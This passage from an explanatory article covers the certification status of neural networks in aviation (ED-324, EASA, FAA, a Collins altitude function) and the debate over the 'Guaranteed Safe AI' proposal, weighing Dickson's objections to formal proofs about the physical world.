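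The industry standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing it together. When EUROCAE invited comments on a draft (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), the two bodies were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting reports to follow in June 2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D on a scale where A is the most critical, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA will not accept networks at levels A and B for now either. In his 2026 talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov expects formal methods to "play a large role" in putting machine learning on aircraft, though he works for Collins, which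 develops such methods.

The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it is concerned about the standard's focus on the development process and wants evidence about the finished model. The characteristics it asks about include sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A verifier can bound this change, so the FAA's approach may suit formal proof better than a process standard does.

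There seems to be no public record of a certified product whose approval relied on a formal proof about a neural network. The closest case is a Collins function that uses a small network instead of a slower algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function because a wrong recommendation carries little risk, which puts it at level D. The FAA and Collins have agreed on how to show that the network meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues list test results as evidence that it works and mention no proof. They wrote in 2025 that EASA's first approvals of systems with machine learning were due by the end of that year.

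### Extending proof to advanced AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems far more capable than a steering controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Clark Barrett, who chaired the 2019 symposium, is a co-author. The car in the cross-wind is a very small example. The description of the road, wind and sensor is its world model, staying on the road is its specification, and Marabou and Agda together are its verifier.

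One version of the idea avoids analysing a large network. The AI system submits a plan or program with a proof that it is safe, and people need to trust only the proof checker, as with the proof certificates described earlier.

Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such a proof is about the world model, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for the threats that matter most. The clearest example is biology, where proving that a newly designed DNA sequence will harm nobody would require an accurate model of how the human body reacts to it. Better provers would not help, because the missing piece is facts about cells. The specification is also a problem, since there is no formula for "harm", just as there is none for "this picture shows a car".

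Supporters can reply that a world model may be uncertain, as long as it covers everything that could happen. But the more possibilities the model covers, the harder it is for a controller to pass. In the car example, if the wind may change by 2 in each step instead of 1, the tolerance in Φ shrinks from 1.25 to 0.25. At 2.25, the tolerance is zero and no controller can pass. In biology, a model broad enough to be certainly true might rule out every useful action.

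Another reply is to monitor the world model in operation and switch to a safe fallback when observations contradict it. This is reasonable for a car that can stop, but it helps much less when the harm is irreversible or appears long after the action, as with a pathogen.

A third reply narrows the claim to software and to systems that engineers already model well, such as power grids. Dickson's objection is weak against proofs about software, since a programming language can have an exact mathematical definition. But the narrower claim falls well short of the original ambition, because a proof that a program has no security flaws does not limit what people or other AI systems do with it.

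Work on the proposal has continued. In 2024 ARIA, a British government research agency, started a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. Proof tools also take less labour to build now, as Vibecheck showed, which weakens the objection that formal methods need too much expert labour. Dickson's objection still stands, because writing proofs faster doesn't give an AI system more information about the world.

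Proofs about physical systems remain hard even with an agreed world model, as the unsolved spacecraft docking benchmark showed. So far, the evidence supports Dickson on broad claims about the physical world, and Dalrymple and colleagues mainly on software and on narrow systems where engineers understand the physics.
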